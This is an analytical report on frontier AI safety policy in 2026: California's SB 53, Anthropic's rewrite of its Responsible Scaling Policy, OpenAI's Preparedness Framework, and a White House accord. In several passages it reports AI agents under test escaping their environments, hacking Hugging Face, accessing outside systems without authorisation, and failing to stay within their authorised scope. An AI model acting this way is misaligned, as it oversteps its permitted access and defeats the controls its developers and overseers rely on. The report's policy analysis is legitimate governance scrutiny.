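In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the incident, which Wiener called a mistake. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Using deception to get around a developer's controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a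 test designed to provoke it.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before the hack. In August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other companies' security. It also wanted stronger measures to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal controls.

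California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November without waiting for an amendment, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

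The reported claims rest on older, general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, much less than SB 53's maximum. But he also wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty when a company breaks its framework, so the general laws may be more powerful.

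OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

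### What the companies lobbied for

Anthropic has the best record of supporting these laws, but it consistently preferred disclosure to rules set by the state. In July 2024 it asked for major changes to SB 1047, including less enforcement before harm occurred. In August, after Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. He pointed out that some companies still had no safety policy, and that nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs.

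Anthropic supported SB 53 outright. In the letter the committee printed, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed, naming the RSP as an example. It praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It also warned that without a law, companies might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete.

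That letter supports both sides of the argument. Anthropic used its voluntary policy as a reason to pass a law, as the defenders had predicted. But Anthropic already largely complied with the law it wanted, and it compared that law favourably with a stricter one.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. A year later, while legislators were considering SB 53, it wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This was much closer to what critics had feared, because it would have let a company meet a binding state law through a voluntary agreement. The EU's Code is demanding, however, so OpenAI was not simply asking to be left unregulated.

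Google and Meta also objected to SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI are not in the committee's list of positions on SB 53, but they were not necessarily neutral. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In the arguments that the committee printed, these groups complained about penalties, trade secrets and whistleblower rules, and about a revenue threshold that would miss a small company with a dangerous model. They did not claim that voluntary policies made the law unnecessary.

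Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's Code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Federal preemption could have made the state bills irrelevant. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. OpenAI proposed exempting companies from state rules if they entered a voluntary partnership with the federal government. This is probably the clearest example of a leading developer proposing voluntary cooperation in place of binding state law, although the proposal relied on a new arrangement with the government rather than on the company's Preparedness Framework alone.

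In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta and others were urging the Senate to accept it. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency standard, which he said would put into law what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

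That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress adopted a weaker national rule that preempted state laws, companies could lose their obligations under SB 53 even if California left the law unchanged. By August 2026, OpenAI was presenting the state laws as a possible basis for a national standard.

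### Did the pilots become law, or did the law adopt the companies' terms?

The frameworks clearly influenced the laws. Williams and Freund say they served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. In the text of SB 53, California's legislators found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. This is the strongest evidence for the testbed claim, because lawmakers found a fault in a voluntary practice and legislated to correct it.

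These laws corrected the fault that was easiest to correct. Critics had also complained that companies set their own thresholds, judged their own results and never said how much risk they would accept, and SB 53 still allows all of this. It doesn't require a company to promise a halt, and if a company does promise one, the law binds it only until the company amends its framework. Hubinger had hoped that governments would adopt the commitments and tighten them, but on this central point California only requires companies to keep whatever promises they make.

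A defender can reply that these are first laws. Illinois added audits less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, which suggests that a weak law need not block a stronger one. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. If California uses its incident reports to close the gap that the July hack exposed, that would further support Hubinger's expectation that one law leads to another. But the audits show that legislators can add checks on compliance, which is different from deciding what companies must achieve.

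It is much harder to say what would have happened without the policies. The EU would very probably still have had a law on powerful models, because its negotiations were well advanced before Anthropic published its policy. The Code of Practice would have drawn on less industry experience, and might have been stricter, vaguer or later.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 a year after Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, which counts against a strong version of the charge that these policies forestall regulation. The policies may still have influenced what happened after Newsom vetoed the bill, when supporters needed one he would sign and the companies already had an alternative to state standards. This is plausible because, in experiments on environmental programmes, voluntary action reduced people's demand for strict rules. Without the companies' policies, Newsom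 might have signed a tougher law, or there might have been no law.

Ordinary lobbying could also explain much of the laws' weakness. New York and California each cut their originally proposed maximum penalty by 90%. The companies already had their frameworks before either cut, so their existence alone can't explain why legislators proposed higher penalties and then lowered them.

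## February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models if it lacked adequate safeguards in version 3.0 of its RSP, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. It had not yet had to stop for any model, but its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, could see no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without a pause that might last for years.

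### What changed between versions 2.2 and 3.0

Anthropic organised the new policy around a list of dangerous abilities. For each one, the policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and those it recommends to the whole industry. Several former requirements are now recommendations.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
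| Halting | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | A delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Present safeguards against biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | ASL-4 security, a requirement at higher thresholds | About the same level, as a recommendation to the industry |
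| Automated AI research | One threshold for replacing a junior researcher, another for dramatically faster progress | One threshold, for two years of progress in one |
| Argument for safety once AI can do a junior researcher's job | An "affirmative case" that the risks are acceptable | No such promise; a "strong argument" recommended at the new, higher threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
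| Plans for stronger safeguards | Higher ASLs, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models and their safeguards | An overall Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic withdrew promises about more capable future models. It did not lower any safeguard it already had, as Williams and Freund point out in their analysis for GovAI, a research organisation. A future model might, for example, help a team of experts make a biological weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model show that even well-resourced attackers could not get this help by using or stealing the model. That would probably require the fourth of the five security levels defined by the American research institute RAND. Anthropic itself promises only to apply protections as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses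 and to advise policymakers.

The difference is also large for threats from insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic had decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop its best-placed employees. It now recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers guard against malicious acts by any employee, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

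Version 2.2 required Anthropic to give the public an affirmative case once a model could do a junior researcher's whole job. Version 3.0 has a new category, high-stakes sabotage, that may cover some of the same models. It concerns AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could, for instance, corrupt the training of their successors. For models in this category, Anthropic promises only to describe the models, its monitoring and the risk.

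### Weaker safeguards unless competitors match stronger ones

Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic also changed the safeguards it starts with. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if a competitor's lagged. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The table shows how the two policies would treat a model that can automate AI research.

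| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Under version 2.2 | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a comparable model | Full safeguards, or a pause | A strong argument that the risk is contained, or a delay for as long as the lead lasts |
| All those with comparable models have strong safeguards | Full safeguards, or a pause | Safeguards at least as good as theirs, or a delay |
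| One is about to cross a threshold with weak safeguards, which seriously endangers the world | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic's own planned safeguards, with no promise to wait |
| Too little to tell | Full safeguards, or a pause | Anthropic's own planned safeguards, with no promise to wait |

The last row may be the usual case, because Anthropic wrote that in many cases it would not have enough information to tell whether its conditions applied. When that information is missing, the new policy leaves the weaker safeguards in place, whereas the old policy kept the strong ones.

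Both promises to delay also apply only to models that can automate research. If a model could help make new biological weapons but could not automate research, Anthropic would not be committed to waiting, even with a long lead. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to put in place even the safeguards it has promised for itself.

Campos suggested a similar conditional promise in 2023, but his included reliable enforcement, whereas Anthropic relies on its own estimate of what competitors are doing.

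### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

To make up for what it withdrew, Anthropic promised to publish more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic's examples include "moonshot" research on security and a method for attacking its own safeguards that works better than the combined efforts of hundreds of outside testers. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and will grade its own progress. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it.

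Karnofsky expects staff to do much of this work to avoid embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews. In his experience, the old policy worked mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew its leaders had publicly declared a goal. He does not think staff ever sacrificed everything else to meet it, even when the formal penalty for missing it was a pause. Williams and Freund would have liked some firmer promises that put little burden on Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals.

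The Risk Reports, a more substantial addition, cover all of Anthropic's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, discuss whether it is meeting its own recommendations to the industry, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If it believes the total risk from AI is high but continues development partly because competitors create the same danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if that argument plays a major role.

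Anthropic has still not said how much risk it would accept. In version 2.2 it promised to keep risks below acceptable levels, but gave no figure. It now weighs risks against benefits instead, so it could judge a model very dangerous and release it anyway. It would have to say so in the report, though the law doesn't guarantee the public this information. Williams and Freund think the reports contain broadly what companies must tell regulators under SB 53 and the EU's Code, but companies can keep much of that confidential.

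Outside review was compulsory only if a report both covered a model that could automate research and left out information that an outside researcher would need to assess its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, board or Trust would decide whether a report left out that much. The rules for a review were fairly strict. Reviewers could have no financial interest in Anthropic, they would see an almost complete report, and they could publish their criticisms as long as they revealed no confidential information.

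Karnofsky defended the narrow requirement by arguing that almost nobody had experience of such reviews, and that it would be hard to answer an unfair reviewer in public without revealing secrets. He said a voluntary review of the first report was already under way, and accepted that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally have been lower. Until reviews become routine, the company will mostly be assessing itself.

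### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by 8 July:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) reworded the threshold for automated research. It also made clear that Anthropic might pause in situations the policy did not list.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Trust demand an outside review of any Risk Report and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) reworded the threshold for new biological weapons. A model previously had to "significantly help" an expert team. Now it has to replace the scarce expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.
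- Version 3.4 (8 July) changed the research threshold again. It also reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete Risk Report, from all regular staff to at least 200, and required the company to disclose that it had cut something from the public version.

The Trust can now require a review even if no model can automate research and the public report leaves out nothing important. This is an improvement, although the review may be private. The statement about pausing is worth less, because Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer but sets no condition under which it must pause.

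The changes to the research threshold matter more than they seem to because the threshold also determines when the two promises to delay apply. In version 3.1, Anthropic considered the threshold crossed if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or automation had doubled the rate of AI progress. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow ninefold a year. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth.

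In April, Anthropic measured the doubling against the progress it would expect without significant help from AI. In July it added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress it had observed before AI contributed much. Suppose the fastest past growth was ninefold a year, and growth would now have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but automated research keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because two years of threefold growth also make ninefold. That could be enough to cross the April threshold, but crossing the July one would take 81-fold growth in a year.

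Anthropic said it wants to catch the start of runaway progress, which AI that only offsets a slowdown might never cause. This is reasonable, and the company recorded the change openly. But its models could now do much of its research without crossing the threshold by this route. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to define, and it had used three definitions in less than five months.

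### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that no single developer controls the total risk from AI. If one stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, it wrote, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quoted an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

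This is close to what Campos called the "white knight clause", and his objection still applies, because every leading company can say it is one of the careful ones. Karnofsky's version relies less on Anthropic's virtue. He did not think the other companies were waiting for somebody else to stop first, and he expected some of them to treat a pause as an opportunity. He also thought a proposal for a truce is more credible from a company leading the race than from one that has dropped out.

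A second reason was that the evidence was inconclusive. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the test results would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it was in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky feared that a company that halted on evidence like this would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

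He also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it could have been forced into a long halt, which he expected to bring little public benefit. He described enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but his account is direct evidence for the critics' claim that companies would be tempted to reinterpret awkward thresholds. Removing the threat of a forced halt should reduce that temptation but won't eliminate it, because a report that a model is very dangerous would still be bad for business.

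Finally, Anthropic argued that some of the safeguards might be impossible without help from governments. It quoted RAND's statement that the fifth and highest security level is "currently not possible". However, the level Anthropic moved into its recommendations is the fourth. The public evidence on that level is mainly Karnofsky's judgement that the company could not reliably stop state-backed attackers in time. He said that staff preparing for ASL-4 had to choose between desperate long shots and small improvements, and that people work better towards goals they might reach.

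Karnofsky's account also makes it more likely that Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security rule, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, partly because it could not meet a stricter reading of the rule. Some employees had believed that under ASL-3 even technical staff with authorised access should be unable to steal a model, while others had a lower standard in mind. Karnofsky considered the higher standard unrealistic in the time available.

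He had argued for the larger rewrite since February 2025, and gave two reasons for not waiting until the company had to use its escape clause. Competitors would have taken a last-minute change as a sign that companies drop such promises when they become inconvenient. Until then, staff would have had to work towards two incompatible plans.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Version 1.0 supports this reading, since it committed Anthropic to halt scaling, hold back new models, or both, if its safeguards fell behind. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, also described the policy as a pledge to stop building AI tools if their abilities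 outstripped the company's capacity to control them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and had made later agreements harder to trust. He saw a pattern, because employees had earlier given the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. Still, he thanked the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it. He thought Anthropic should now describe its plans as intentions and stop using the word "commitment".

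Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy had always contained an escape clause and a procedure for amendments. The clause is the weaker defence because it applied only if a competitor was seriously endangering the world. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it changed the policy without invoking the clause. It also described its old commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the commitment was conditional all along.

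The right to amend is a better defence, because Anthropic had openly reserved it and the board approved the new version. But a promise that a company can cancel when it becomes expensive gives outsiders little to rely on. Habryka argued in 2023 that the policy could not make clear when Anthropic would pause if its leaders could change the conditions.

Karnofsky's personal defence is stronger than the company's. He said his theory had always depended on legislation, and that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. This fits his 2023 essay, in which he hoped that agreement on a conditional halt would lead to well-enforced regulation. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent, but complained that other employees had described something much firmer.

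Participants on both sides gave ground:

- Karnofsky accepted that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.
- Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that many of his colleagues had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself.
- Sam Bowman said Anthropic had misjudged what the political environment would be like.
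- Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he still wanted to hold the company accountable.

Thomas also revealed that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. After that, Anthropic published two more versions that still contained the pause commitment, and it named the RSP in its letter supporting SB 53. The company had not yet decided to drop the commitment, and according to Mowshowitz the board approved the change only shortly before publication. Even so, officials and job applicants could not have known that the commitment was in doubt.

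### Why Hubinger could say that regulation had not followed

Evan Hubinger, who had called the policies "pauses done right", said after the revision that people should give less weight to his original theory. The theory depended on the policies becoming regulation, which he considered extremely unlikely. Yet the EU's Code and SB 53 already applied, and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act. Anthropic listed all three among the RSP's successes.

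Both statements can be true because they are about different parts of a policy. Governments had made companies publish safety frameworks and follow them. Hubinger's theory also required governments to make the most important commitments compulsory and then tighten them. Karnofsky made the same distinction. He thought the law now required companies to have a policy, but that no government had come close to requiring demanding safeguards or a halt.

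One commenter objected that this was too pessimistic about Europe. Companies that sign the EU's Code agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic signed it, so it may still have an obligation to the European regulator that is close to the commitment to pause it withdrew from the RSP. The strength of that obligation depends on how far the regulator is willing to challenge the company's own judgment of acceptable risk.

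Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, made a version of the forestalling charge, arguing that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider stricter regulation. Thomas replied that the policy was intended to show that the commitments worked and so make them easier to put into law. He thought this had failed because the politics changed, other companies did not adopt enough of the substance, and nobody could write thresholds years ahead that were both precise and sensible. He saw learning this last point as partly a success because, in his view, it is better to discover a bad rule in a voluntary policy than in a statute.

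This is the strongest form of the testbed argument, but the trial supports a narrower conclusion than Thomas's. Anthropic learned that its thresholds were ambiguous, which lawmakers would want to know. It also found that stopping alone would put it at too great a disadvantage, but lawmakers can learn little from this about a rule that applied to every competitor. If anything, the experience strengthens the case for such a rule. Williams and Freund therefore argued that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had, though they recognised that the political climate made this difficult.

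Some critics thought Anthropic was treating that climate as beyond its influence. One suggested that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, should tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky had argued that governments more readily require what companies already do. Mowshowitz objected that, by this reasoning, a company that commits itself to less also gives governments less to write into law.

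### The forecasts of 2023 and the charge of safety-washing

One of the critics' main predictions was that a company would weaken its policy when the policy was going to force a long halt, and this is almost exactly what happened. Anthropic weakened its policy before any model had reached the relevant threshold, which is better than doing so afterwards, but its reasons were largely the ones Campos had expected companies to give. Hubinger had thought there was a reasonable chance that the policy would one day make Anthropic wait. According to Mowshowitz, the prediction market on this question was at about 0% by April 2026.

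The defenders' prediction that a promise would make safety work urgent was also fairly accurate. Karnofsky believes the RSP made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams had to cooperate, for instance to run the classifiers cheaply and to decide which customers could have exemptions. He was unsure whether the result justified the effort, and he is not a neutral judge, but outsiders can test the safeguards.

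Chris Painter of METR, which had proposed these policies under its earlier name, ARC Evals, thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk had not kept up with AI's abilities. He liked the plans for public reports but worried that without a fixed threshold the danger might increase gradually, without the single moment of alarm that the policies were designed to provide.

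The withdrawal is evidence against the charge of safety-washing for the period since February 2026, but evidence for it in the period before. A company that wanted only to look safe would have kept a popular promise for as long as possible and then found a reason to ignore it. Williams and Freund considered that option, along with pausing, and concluded that openly withdrawing the promise was the best of the three.

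The withdrawal supports the charge of safety-washing for the years before it. Anthropic benefited from a public impression that its own staff now call exaggerated, and Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who worried about safety. But safety-washing also requires a motive, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for the exaggeration. Nobody has shown that the company meant to deceive anyone, and some of the people who described the policy as binding probably believed it was.

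Anthropic could also have been plainer in February. In its announcement, it explained the reasons for the new policy at length but did not use the word "pause". Readers learned from press reports and from Karnofsky that the company had dropped the commitment, which Karnofsky called the biggest change in the new version. In the policy's change log, Anthropic describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement.

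### Whether other companies followed

Williams and Freund feared that competitors would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. This finding is consistent with that fear but does not show that Anthropic's revision caused the changes. OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks already made allowances for rivals' actions before version 3.0 appeared.

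Karnofsky hoped other companies would copy the new policy, including its Risk Reports and Roadmap. He thought they would lose little by giving up their promises to halt, because he did not believe any leading company would pause or significantly slow development on the basis of such a policy.

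## Incidents, pauses and a voluntary accord, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training and testing to improve their security, after AI agents under test at several companies had accessed outside systems without authorisation. The pauses were mostly not due to the companies' safety policies. Both chief executives then called for federal rules. Their companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House, which revived the dispute over whether promises would replace law, in much the same form as in 2023.

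### What the companies held back

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The table lists the main pauses and release decisions. "Critical" is the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| When | What the company held back | Stated reason | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
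| Summer | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The July hack of Hugging Face | No |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on its Astra model that did not meet new security controls | Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks | Partly, because Critical models need safeguards during development |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | It wanted better security and more evidence of good behaviour | Not clearly |
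| 1 September | OpenAI: general access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | Astra had reached Critical | Yes, though OpenAI chose the restriction |
| September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | Safety and security work after another agent escaped | Apparently not |
| Autumn | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet its safety standards | Possibly |
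| Summer | Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Its own incidents | No |
| By 1 December | Anthropic: initial training of new frontier models, for six weeks | A decision unrelated to any incident | Apparently not |

Only the limit on Astra's cyber abilities follows clearly from a threshold. The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a Critical model before release, and OpenAI did this partly by reserving the strongest abilities for a small group of testers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its earlier pauses to the hack and the first evidence about Astra, and said it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

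GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives it as an example of a model the company held back to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If OpenAI also considered this model Critical, that failure could have meant that its safeguards did not meet the framework's requirements. Otherwise, managers applied a standard of their own.

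In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described its summer pauses as decisions to put safety ahead of speed. It did not attribute them to any threshold in its RSP. It had made similar decisions before the incidents became known. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The six-week delay came later. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch, cites Anthropic's statement that no incident had prompted the delay.

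These measures burdened the companies. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safeguards on Astra could also interrupt customers' legitimate tasks. A company that only wanted to look careful could have done much less. But the known pauses lasted weeks, and Anthropic had withdrawn its pause commitment to avoid a halt that might have lasted years.

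Managers who pause voluntarily can also decide when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run once it had met security requirements that it had written itself during the summer. Outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the framework, and OpenAI did not need their agreement that the new requirements were strict enough.

The incidents also exposed a weakness in relying on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, whereas these were failures to contain models and make them respect limits. Anthropic wrote in September that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A letter from Rep. Casar's office noted that Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. One company's disclosure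 therefore led another to find its own problem, which is a good argument for compulsory disclosure. The delay also supports Campos's complaint that the policies had no reliable way to find dangers their authors had not anticipated.

### How OpenAI applied its rule for Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must work during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI had no Critical models when it wrote this, and expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, summarised the Critical level in the original 2023 framework as "do not train further".

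On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It introduced stricter controls and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. Eleven days later, some training and testing of Astra was continuing under the new controls, while a significant amount remained on hold. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI classified the model as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

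OpenAI can defend this as consistent with its rule. The requirement to halt applies only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI began announcing them on the day it gave the warning. It also did not formally classify Astra as Critical until it had tested those safeguards. A critic can reply that the framework requires OpenAI to stop and set the standard before continuing, whereas OpenAI set it while part of the work went on.

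The text doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't specify where OpenAI must publish a Critical standard or how detailed that standard must be. OpenAI had defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by pointing to ambiguous wording in the same document. Read literally, "halt further development" implies a more complete stop than the one that took place.

However, OpenAI classified its own model at the most dangerous level, which delayed the release and restricted what it could sell. Like Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, this counts against the strongest form of the charge about thresholds. But both companies had safeguards ready or nearly ready, so neither case shows what a company would do if the safeguards were years away.

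The safeguards were easier to assess than in earlier releases because OpenAI published some results. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Other protections, such as separate classifiers, would have had to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI did not publish a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether 85% would also have been enough. Stelling and colleagues had found the same omission in every company's framework.

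OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before reaching Critical, but did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting it. When OpenAI classified Astra two weeks later, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by 4 December.

Its practices changed in the meantime. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risk like those that aviation and nuclear power companies produce. This is close to what Campos wanted in 2023, though OpenAI called it an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify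 it.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. But it wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which under the 2025 framework is responsible for assessing whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the new framework adopts this looser wording, the internal check on OpenAI's safety arguments will be weaker, even though the arguments themselves will be more thorough. Commitments in a blog post may also be harder to enforce than the framework itself, which Californian law requires the company to follow.

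### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that refers to the document as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, lists four commitments. Each company must:

- put in place "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave;
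- give an internal team the power to make sure those controls work;
- have an external auditor evaluate how well it has kept the first two commitments;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the team and study the auditor's reports.

These commitments concern governance, where SaferAI had found the widest gap between the typical framework and the best one. Even a short accord could therefore make a real difference.

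The four commitments do not set a capability threshold, a maximum acceptable risk or a condition for halting. The auditor would examine whether a company has controls and a team to run them, so a company could pass while accepting a great deal of risk. It could also choose its own auditor, who would not need a government licence. Cato considers this an advantage because licensing can be slow and rigid. The chemical industry's experience with outside certification is less encouraging.

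### Whether a public promise is enforceable

Cato mainly argues that a voluntary promise can become enforceable once a company makes it in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and it might treat a company's claim to have controls it lacks as deceptive. On this view, the accord combines flexible rules with a penalty for breaking them.

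This works only if the promise is public. By August, the White House had met the leading developers and arranged a voluntary framework. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government was not publishing it. A promise can hardly deceive the public if the public has never seen it, so the September accord was better in this respect.

The promise must also be specific enough to be proved false. The FTC would have a simple case against a company that claimed to have an external auditor but had none. If a company called weak controls "robust", the agency would have to show what the word means, and Cato itself asks who would decide that. Companies therefore have an incentive to promise less, as they do under California's SB 53, because they can then be held to less.

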